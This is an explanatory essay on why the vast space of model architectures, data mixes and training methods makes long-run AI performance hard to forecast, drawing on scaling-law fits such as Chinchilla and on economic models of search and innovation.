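# Why the search space of model architectures, data and training choices makes long-run AI performance hard to predict

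## The question and the choices that decide performance

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer. They have improved quickly since about 2010. Much of the gain came from scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more computation, and part came from better ways of building, training and running the networks. Governments and companies that plan around AI want to know whether its performance will plateau or keep improving over several years.

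Public bodies that have examined the question have tended to leave it open. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. If it accelerates, they match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues judged the evidence available up to October 2025 too weak to exclude any of the four scenarios, and they assigned no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a similar range, with advances that have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

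That is a very wide range for a date so close. One explanation is that performance in 2030 and after depends on how developers are building AI systems by then, and nobody has yet tried most of the possible ways to do so.

### Five kinds of choice

A developer building a model must choose an architecture, meaning the operations the neural network performs and how its layers connect. The Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM in language models, is one example. The developer also chooses the model's size, which is the number of parameters, or values inside the network that training adjusts. Developers do not always choose the largest model they could train. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group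 that tracks trends in the field.

Developers also choose how much data to train on and in what mixture. They used to train models on largely uncurated web text. They now filter and process it heavily and often add synthetic data generated by other models, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes.

The training method is the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and its errors determine how the parameters change. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems with checkable answers and reward the reasoning that leads to correct ones. Most leading models now go through both.

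The last choice is the inference method, or how people use the finished model to produce an answer, including how long it reasons and how many attempts it makes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are the best-known example.

The design space is the set of all combinations of these five things. A recipe fixes the architecture, data mix and training method but leaves the size open, so a developer can run it at different scales. Predicting how a known recipe will perform at ten times the scale is a different problem from predicting which recipe developers will be using in five years.

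The largest AI companies increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of AI. The average score on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Forecasters outside the companies often have to guess which architecture, data and training choices produced a model's performance.

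### What "performance" can mean

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of roughly five each year since 2020. But compute is an input, and judging whether AI is getting better requires a measure of output. There are two main kinds.

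The first is loss, a model's average error in predicting a large body of text it has not seen; lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the error is 0.69; if it was one tenth, the error is 2.30. Researchers like this measure because it changes smoothly as models grow, and the formulas they call scaling laws often describe it well.

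Users care more about task performance, meaning success on tasks or on benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring. A related measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

A plateau occurs when the rate of improvement on a stated measure falls to near zero and stays there. Hobbs and colleagues offer passenger aircraft as a historical parallel. Aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Flying still kept getting safer and cheaper, so in 1960 the answer to whether aircraft would keep improving depended on the measure.

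Measures of AI performance diverge for several reasons. One is that a benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so its curve flattens once models solve the benchmark, even if their abilities keep improving. Another is that errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 95% of the time. An improvement that is barely visible on a chart of accuracy per step is therefore very large on a chart of finished tasks.

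Conversely, loss can fall on schedule while performance on the tasks people care about improves less than they hoped. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, distinguishes several meanings of the claim that AI is "hitting a wall". One is that loss has stopped falling as scaling laws predict, for which the report found little public evidence. Another is that loss is on track but task performance is disappointing; the report found benchmark scores broadly on trend. A third is only that each further step of scaling is harder to pay for and supply, which the report accepted.

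Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. Both were rising, but at an 80% success rate the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing.

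In late 2026, AI performance is high and still rising, but uneven. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, but that these two and four other models all failed to meet the standard for an employee on real work tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate.

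### How large the design space is

To count the possible designs, multiply the number of options for each choice. *pTNAS* (2024), a paper on automated network design, gives the example of a network with six layers, each with five possible widths, which allows 5^6, or 15,625, different networks. If a recipe involves 20 choices with 10 options each, there are 10^20, or a hundred billion billion, possible recipes.

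The numbers are invented but realistic. *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) lists earlier search spaces for image-recognition networks, which contain about 10^11 to 10^17 architectures, and adds one with about 10^110. For language models, *Puzzle* (2024) describes a method that reduces the compute needed to run an existing model by swapping parts of its layers. With 6 options for one part of a layer and 9 for the other, each layer has 54 possible forms, so an 80-layer model has 54^80, or about 10^138, possible architectures. This count doesn't include the choices of data and training method.

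By comparison, the number of very large training runs is tiny. Epoch AI counts only two models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. More than 40 models at that scale came out in 2023, but by then the largest runs used 10^25 FLOP or more, and there were only a few of those. For 2027, Epoch AI projects between about 10 and 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP. At 100 full-scale runs a year, trying all 10^20 recipes would take 10^18 years.

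Developers also run smaller experiments, so they explore far more than the list of released models suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%, over slightly later periods. The rest went to things like experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Even so, developers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible recipes. At a million small experiments a day, getting through 10^20 recipes would take about 270 billion years.

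Such figures can overstate the difficulty of finding a good recipe. Developers don't need to try every recipe, because many are plainly bad and many others are nearly identical. More importantly, if the choices did not affect one another, a developer could start from any recipe, change one choice at a time and keep the best option for each, which would take 181 runs instead of 10^20. *Puzzle* uses a similar shortcut, training and scoring replacement parts locally because a conventional search of the whole space would be too hard. The size of the design space is a serious obstacle only to the extent that choices interact or low-compute tests give misleading results.

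### The argument in four premises

The case against reliable long-run prediction can now be put in order:

1. Long-run performance depends on the best designs that developers have yet to find, as well as on the scale of present ones.
2. Developers can test only a tiny part of the design space, least of all at full scale.
3. Design choices interact and their effects change with scale, so small tests do not settle large ones.
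4. Past data fit both a plateau and continued growth.

Therefore nobody can reliably predict long-run performance, including whether it will plateau.

The conclusion is too easy to defend unless "reliably" is defined. A forecast that allows for everything from stagnation to superhuman ability is unlikely to be wrong, but not very useful. A reliable forecast would be narrow enough to distinguish a plateau from continued growth, and forecasts made the same way would come true about as often as the forecasters said they would.

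Premise 1 has support from people who expect the gains from scaling to run out. A panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford concluded in November 2026 that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects further gains to come mostly from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. If the panel is right, future performance depends largely on designs that do not exist yet. *AI in 2030* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that compute drives progress, that the most important innovations let developers use more of it, and that extrapolating the trend is therefore the right baseline to 2030. But it concedes that algorithmic breakthroughs in areas where AI now struggles are "inherently hard to predict", and it leaves open whether human-level general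 intelligence would require any.

Premise 2 follows almost entirely from arithmetic, and the main dispute is over how much it matters. A search that covers a tiny fraction of a space can still find a design close to the best one if good designs are common enough or the search is well guided.

The evidence for premise 3 is more recent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from small-scale models one by one. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference appears to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale, which supports the premise.

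Premise 4 matters more than it might seem to, because a forecaster does not have to know which designs will win. An insurer can predict quite well how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, thousands of unpredictable discoveries might add up to a steady trend, in which case premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the conclusion false. One candidate for such a trend comes from METR (2026), which found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, though the result depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on how well forecasters can predict later years from a record of that length.

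### What the argument does not claim

Long-run AI performance is hard to predict, but people often confuse this with the separate, weaker claim that nobody can predict the next model. Epoch AI points out that scaling is most predictable when a developer keeps the same architecture and training recipe and only adds compute. Such a developer may know a good deal about its next model before training it. Prediction gets harder the more times the recipe is likely to change before the date being forecast.

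The argument also doesn't imply that a plateau is likely. That is a long-run prediction too, and the four premises support it no better than they support a prediction of rapid growth. On 10 November 2026, the day the Stanford panel published its warning about scaling, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The warning and the forecast are compatible, since better algorithms could more than make up for faltering scaling. Concluding from the panel's warning that AI will stall requires assuming that no such algorithms will be found, and too little of the design space has been explored to show that.

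## How a large design space affects the best design found

A developer that can try only a tiny part of the design space may still find a very good design. If it picks 459 designs at random, the chance that none of them is in the best 1% of the space is 0.99^459, or about 1%. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the space, so it is the same for a million designs as for the 10^138 possible architectures of an 80-layer language model.

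But a design in the top 1% may be nearly as good as the best one or far worse. If the best designs are all about equally good, a few hundred tries will capture nearly all the performance available. If instead one design in a billion is ten times as good as any other, developers have probably not found it yet. Being able to test so little of the space (premise 2) therefore matters only if the very best designs are much better than the good ones.

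### The best of many draws

Economists who study innovation have worked out how the best design improves as people try more designs. Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats every new idea as a combination of existing ingredients, with a quality drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution. Let K be the number of designs tried so far, Z the quality of the best one, and P(x) the tail probability, or the chance that a single new design scores at least x. Jones's theorem concerns K × P(Z), the number of designs tried times the chance that the next one beats the record.

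The record Z is at or below a score x only if all K designs are, which has probability (1 − P(x))^K. For any number m, K × P(Z) is at least m exactly when Z is at or below the score whose tail probability is m/K. Substituting m/K for P(x) shows that K × P(Z) is at least m with probability (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^−m as K grows.

After K designs, the chance that the next one sets a record is roughly 1/K, whatever distribution the designs are drawn from. This is because K × P(Z) approaches the same random distribution, with an average of 1. Jones compares this to daily temperatures. After K days of readings in a stable climate, the chance that today is the hottest so far is 1/K.

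The frequency of records therefore can't be used to detect a ceiling on performance. When the chances are added up, a search should set about seven new records between its thousandth design and its millionth, whether or not there is a ceiling. Only the size of the improvements gives evidence of one, and that size depends on the upper tail of the distribution.

With a Pareto tail, P(x) falls as a power of x, x^−β, and the record grows in proportion to K^(1/β), so trying ten times as many designs always multiplies the record by the same factor. With an exponential tail, e^−θx, which is much thinner, the record grows with the logarithm of K, so trying ten times as many designs adds only a fixed amount. If quality has a ceiling, the record gradually approaches it. For a uniform distribution, where every score up to the ceiling is equally likely, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

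Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, relied on the Pareto case to explain why research employment had risen sharply over forty years while productivity growth had not. With a Pareto tail, if the number of draws grows at a steady percentage rate, so does the productivity of the best technique. With an exponential tail, the same research effort would produce only linear growth, and the percentage rate would fall towards zero.

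Jones showed that the Pareto assumption is unnecessary if the number of draws grows fast enough. If a design can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible designs. When N grows exponentially and researchers evaluate all the combinations, the best design improves exponentially even if the tail is thin. With an exponential tail, going from 20 ingredients to 40 only doubles the performance of the best design, but it raises the number of designs to evaluate from about a million to about a trillion.

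The result also depends on the tail of the distribution. Under the same growth in ingredients, a normal distribution gives exponential improvement at half the rate. A lognormal distribution, which has a slightly thicker tail, gives improvement that keeps accelerating. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, gives only linear improvement. If the distribution has a ceiling, improvement levels off however many designs people try.

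AI developers probably don't get anything like 2^N draws. A new component doubles the number of possible designs, but nobody doubles the number of experiments each time someone invents one. Weitzman (1998) concluded in *Recombinant Growth* that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, because there are always more potential ideas than anyone can process. Jones replies that most combinations are like "chicken ice cream", a phrase he credits to the economist George Akerlof, and that experts can reject them without testing them, much as chess grandmasters ignore nearly all legal moves.

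Jones also has some patent evidence that favours a thin tail. Under a thin tail each new idea is a small improvement, so steady growth needs a rising flow of valuable ideas, whereas Kortum's thick-tailed version needs only a constant flow. The number of breakthrough patents in the United States rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. None of this evidence is specific to AI. If the number of serious AI experiments grows exponentially and no faster, performance would grow linearly under a thin tail and exponentially under a thick one.

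### What past records reveal about the tail

A made-up example shows how well a forecaster could tell from past progress which tail applies. The typical record after K designs is defined here as the score x at which K × P(x) equals 1, so that on average one design in K reaches it. The table gives typical records for four distributions, with numbers chosen so that all four records are at or near 10 after 1,000 designs.

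| Designs tried | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Exponential, rate 0.691 | The same exponential, cut off at 12 | Pareto, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 100 |

The record after 1,000 designs is almost no help in telling the uniform distribution from the Pareto, even though their outcomes differ by a factor of ten by a million designs. Adding earlier records would let a forecaster separate the two with some confidence. A record that rose only from 9.9 after 100 designs to 10.0 after 1,000 suggests the uniform distribution, while a rise from 4.6 to 10.0 over the same span suggests the Pareto.

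The two exponential columns are nearly identical up to 1,000 designs, but then one stops near 12 while the other reaches 20. Even with no ceiling, chance would put the record after 1,000 designs anywhere between 8.4 and 14.3 in nine searches out of ten, so a difference of 0.3 can't be detected. Past records can be used to detect a ceiling that the search has already reached, but not to rule out one just above the current best.

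In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) measured one such tail for hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). They trained 1,024 models with randomly chosen settings in each of three cases: a small language model, a language model adapted to a reasoning test, and an image classifier. In all three, the better scores closely followed a distribution with a best achievable average, which the researchers could estimate.

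Near the best settings, error rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. If h settings effectively matter, the share of random tries whose error falls within a small gap of the lowest possible error is proportional to the gap raised to the power h/2. By Jones's theorem, and ignoring random variation between identical runs, the typical gap between the best of K tries and the lowest possible error then shrinks as K^(−2/h). Ten times as many tries therefore cut the gap tenfold if two settings matter, but only by a factor of about three if four do.

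Good settings are also common. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of random settings whose loss came within a fixed distance of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million.

When only the hyperparameters of a fixed architecture vary, performance has a ceiling, and a modest random search gets close to it. But each architecture and range of settings has its own ceiling. Sampling whole recipes of architecture, data and training choices would take far more training runs, because researchers would have to tune each recipe before they could judge it fairly. There is therefore least evidence about the upper tail of recipe performance, which matters most for long-run performance.

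### Designs made of interacting parts

Developers rarely create an entire design from scratch. They usually keep most of an existing design and change part of it, so their search has to be modeled differently.

In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) tried to explain why manufacturing costs so often fall as a power of cumulative output. Muth assumed that a manufacturer searches at random within a fixed population of possible methods and switches whenever it finds a cheaper one. Under these assumptions, costs follow the power law, but they fall slowly at first, improve irregularly and eventually stop falling.

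*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple explanation of the power law. Suppose a new method is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1, and the current method costs c. The chance that the new method is cheaper is c, and a cheaper one halves the cost on average. Each success therefore brings the same average percentage reduction, but successes get rarer as the cost falls. After t attempts, the average cost is 1/(1 + t).

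As with aircraft, whether progress has plateaued depends on the measure. After 999 attempts the cost is around 0.001, and it can fall only about 0.001 further because it can't go below zero. But output per dollar has risen about a thousandfold and will rise another thousandfold by the millionth attempt.

McNerney and colleagues then consider a technology with n components whose costs add up to the total. Changing one component affects d of them, counting itself. A new engine, for example, may require a different gearbox. The search repeats four steps:

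1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw new costs at random for all d.
4. Keep the changes if the combined cost of those components has fallen, and otherwise discard them.

In the long run the total cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts, d is the number of components each attempt changes, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The exponent depends on d because all d new costs have to be low enough together, which becomes very unlikely once the existing ones are low. Cutting the cost tenfold takes ten times as many attempts if γd is 1, and a thousand times as many if γd is 3. When γd is 3, each doubling of attempts lowers the cost by about 20%, a common figure in the history of manufacturing.

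Adding components makes the design space exponentially larger and prolongs the slow start, but the number of components does not appear in the exponent. The long-run rate of improvement depends on how many other components each change disturbs, so the argument depends more on premise 3 than on premise 2.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested this prediction on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. To estimate how much the parts of each technology interact, they counted how often its patents used six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that tend to appear when one part causes trouble for another. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, with a p-value of 0.002.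 That would explain about a third of the variation between technologies, which is quite good for such a crude measure.

In most real technologies, some components are more interconnected than others. A component can improve when the search picks either it or another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The slowest-improving component eventually makes up most of the total cost, so it determines how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues call such components bottlenecks and replace d in the exponent with the value for the worst bottleneck.

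The number of bottlenecks determines whether progress is smooth. McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-component designs, each 50,000 times. In one, four components were tied for slowest to improve, and the total cost fell steadily because random variation averaged out across them. In another, a single component was much slower than the others. Its cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and so did the total cost. During a flat stretch, progress would appear to an observer to have stalled, although the search was continuing as before.

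### When many small steps make progress smooth

The model with several equal bottlenecks suggests the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that progress is unpredictable. Total progress can be steadier when people search a large space in many small steps than when they search a small space in a few big ones.

Luck averages out as the number of gains grows, as it does across an insurer's customers. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of separate gains whose sizes vary independently, with a standard deviation equal to their average. With four gains a year, the standard deviation of the total is 50% of its average. With 100 gains it is 10%, and with 10,000 it is 1%. When there are many gains, a forecaster who knows roughly how many to expect and how large they tend to be can predict the total quite well.

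Thin tails also make the record easier to predict. In the example above, the record from the exponential distribution would fall between 8.4 and 14.3 after 1,000 designs in nine searches out of ten. After a million designs, the range would be 18.4 to 24.3. The range is just as wide, but the typical record has doubled, so the forecast is more precise in percentage terms. With the Pareto tail, the range is 7 to 27 after 1,000 designs and 69 to 269 after a million, so the upper figure is about four times the lower one in both cases. If AI designs have a thick tail, even a forecaster who knew the exact distribution and number of experiments would face a wide range of outcomes.

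Technologies outside AI have often improved in jumps. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports product-level data for a range of technical functions. In three-year periods that began with an advance, that first advance accounted for an average of 79.3% of the period's improvement. This figure probably overstates how uneven progress is, because the sample includes only periods that start with a gain. Even so, such a large share would be unlikely if leading products improved continuously in small steps.

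A more basic limit is that averaging only removes luck that is specific to each gain. Ten thousand improvements that all depend on a growing supply of chips will shrink together if the supply stops growing. The same is true of improvements that all refine one training method, once that method can't be improved much further. A trend can also be smooth right up to a ceiling, as the cut-off exponential shows. The averaging argument supports a forecast for as long as developers keep searching the same kind of space in the same way, with resources that grow as before, but it can't establish how long that will last.

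### How AI research differs from random search

Jones, Muth, and McNerney and colleagues all assume random draws from a fixed distribution, and most of their results also require the draws to be independent. AI research violates all of these assumptions, and the violations have opposing effects.

Most of the designs that developers try are similar to each other. A thousand variants of the Transformer share most of their parts and tend to perform similarly, so they may be equivalent to only a few dozen independent draws. Jones leaves correlated draws to future research but expects the theorem to hold if the correlation between designs falls quickly as they share fewer ingredients. If it falls slowly, developers have explored even less of the design space than their number of experiments suggests, and a run of disappointing results may only mean that little improvement remains within one group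 of similar designs. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) documents that even automated research systems reuse earlier discoveries. These systems can also get stuck. In a comparison in *PrimeScientist* (2026), one system levelled off at a score of 0.73 on a task where another reached about 0.89.

Researchers also learn which designs are worth trying. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer, who knows some science and remembers past designs, should do better than trial and error. Such learning makes good designs easier to find than the theory implies, but it also makes the pace of discovery harder to calculate, because the pace then depends on how quickly researchers' understanding improves as well as on how many experiments they run.

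*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes a sugarcane breeding station in Barbados that grew seedlings from random crosses and kept the best. The station released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, then only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1928, this record gave good reason to predict a plateau. The next year, the station began crossing plants deliberately for desired traits, and by 1939 this programme had produced 14 commercially important varieties. Over that decade, random crossing needed 13,000 seedlings for each success. Deliberate crossing needed 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, so its returns were already diminishing too.

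Evenson and Kislev built a model around this pattern. Applied research draws from a fixed distribution, and basic research shifts the distribution upwards. Without basic research, the expected gain from another trial eventually falls below its cost, and the technology stagnates permanently. If both kinds of research continue at constant rates, the technology eventually improves at the rate set by basic research. More trials narrow the gap between what is in use and what current knowledge allows, but don't raise the long-run rate.

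If AI works in a similar way, the number of experiments is a poor guide to long-run performance. Forecasters would need to predict how often researchers will make discoveries comparable to deliberate crossing, such as new kinds of architecture or training method, and how far each will shift the distribution. That supports premise 1, that long-run performance depends on designs nobody has found yet. Kortum (1994) left such shifts out of *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* to keep the model simple, but noted that discoveries might well create general knowledge that improves later draws.

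The design space is also growing. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) presents a mathematical model of how human tools accumulated, in which every successful invention becomes an ingredient for later ones and so enlarges the set of possible combinations. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) reports a similar pattern in American patents, where the number of possible combinations has kept increasing even though fundamentally new components now appear more slowly. Jones argues that a fixed distribution can accommodate this growth because people have to discover designs in a certain order. The smartphone's quality was fixed all along, but nobody could have drawn it from the distribution before the telephone and the semiconductor existed.

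A growing design space doesn't guarantee a growing supply of good ideas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) examines successive breakthroughs in AI, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models. Each breakthrough increased the number of ideas the field could support, but the field also used up those ideas faster than before. This finding is about ideas, not model performance, which can keep rising through scale alone. But if the pattern continues, both the rapid progress just after a breakthrough and the slowdown that follows will be a misleading basis for long-run forecasts, since neither shows when the next breakthrough will come.

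## What scaling laws predict for one fixed recipe

Developers often use the same recipe for a while to train larger and larger models. As long as the recipe stays the same, they can train a series of small models, fit a formula to the losses, and use it to predict the loss of a model that would take hundreds of times as much compute to train.

### The formula and how researchers fit it

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

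L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

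E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if the model and its training dataset were infinitely large. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. Even a perfect model can't always predict which word a writer will choose next.

To estimate the constants, the researchers trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each run gave one combination of N, D and L. They then used an optimisation program to adjust the five constants until the formula's losses matched the measured ones as closely as possible. They chose an error measure that gives little weight to outliers, and started the program from many different guesses because it can settle on a poor solution.

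*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data from the same experiments and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula can predict the loss of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is more than four times as large as any model in the fit.

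- The size term is 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478, or 0.0815.
- The data term is 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658, or 0.0752.
- Adding the irreducible loss gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

A loss of 1.97 means the model typically gives a probability of about 14% to the token that comes next. At the irreducible loss, that probability would be 16%. If a developer increases N and D together, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above E. The formula therefore implies that loss will plateau very gradually at E.

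### Why two fits give different floors

Hoffmann and colleagues' own estimates were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The table shows the losses calculated from each set of constants, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and for the theoretical limit.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
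| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

For a model well inside the range of the experiments, the two fits predict almost the same loss. Their predictions differ by 0.05 at Chinchilla's size and by 0.12 as parameters and data grow without limit. The original fit predicts a lower loss for the trillion-parameter model than the refit allows at any scale. Training such a model would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 took.

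Much of the disagreement comes from a mistake in fitting the original constants. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 usable data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. The original constants fitted these points poorly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their program had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the program stopped too early. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

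The early stop also made the estimates look far too certain. The original paper reported an interval 0.001 wide for the exponent that governs how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and their interval was roughly 50 times as wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart again with more precise software and found an interval nearly as wide as theirs.

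Even a correct fit leaves the floor uncertain, because researchers can only estimate it by extrapolating far beyond any experiment. The refit's E has a standard error of 0.03, so it could easily be wrong by 0.06 in either direction, and Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.157 above it. This irreducible loss also depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens, so it is not a limit on what AI can do. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to losses on C4, a public collection of web pages, which gives an E of about 1.87.

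### How the 2020 law misjudged the balance of parameters and data

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of a model halves the number of tokens it can train on. This is because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs compute C of roughly 6ND. If we replace D with C/(6N) in the formula and find the N that minimises the loss, the best model size is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). With the refitted constants, a is 0.51, so a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much data.

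Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had estimated that a was 0.73. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With a thousand times as much compute, their law implies that the best model would be about 155 times as large but trained on only 6.5 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both about 32-fold.

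Developers mostly followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

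In the refitted formula, Gopher's extra parameters give it a smaller size term than Chinchilla (0.050 versus 0.081), but its smaller dataset gives it a larger data term (0.132 versus 0.075). Its total predicted loss is therefore higher, at 2.000 versus 1.974.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the error partly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower over the course of a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. To estimate the loss for smaller amounts of data, they used measurements from partway through longer runs, before the learning rate had finished falling. This made small datasets look less useful than they were. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than those in the 2022 experiments.

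Two later studies, cited in *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025), attribute most of the discrepancy to another cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model's parameters.

None of these problems was obvious from the fit. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign, even in their largest models, that the trends were breaking down. Their simplest formulas also have no irreducible loss, the floor below which loss cannot fall, so doubling the number of parameters always cuts the loss by about 5%. The researchers recognised that this could not continue until loss reached zero. They estimated that the laws would break down at a loss of about 1.7, where two of their fitted trends would contradict each other, but they considered the figure highly uncertain. A law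 with no floor and a law with a floor at 1.8 both looked convincing over the range researchers had tested.

### Delphi's forecast

Publishing a forecast before the result is known is a harder test of scaling laws. The Marin team, which develops language models in the open, did this in 2026 with a set of models called Delphi. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of them, reports that the team forecast the final loss of its largest run to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself.

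That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on about 628 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP, as Marin documents. The recipe fixed the architecture, the optimiser and the mixture of web text, code and mathematics. It also included rules for changing other settings with scale, such as lowering the learning rate for longer runs. Without such rules, a setting that suits a small model can be wrong for a large one, and the scaling law would then underestimate what the large model could achieve.

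If the loss is near 2, an error of 0.2% is about 0.004. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase in compute up to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.38. This suggests that the forecast missed by around 1% of the improvement, though the comparison is only approximate because Marin's data and tokens were different.

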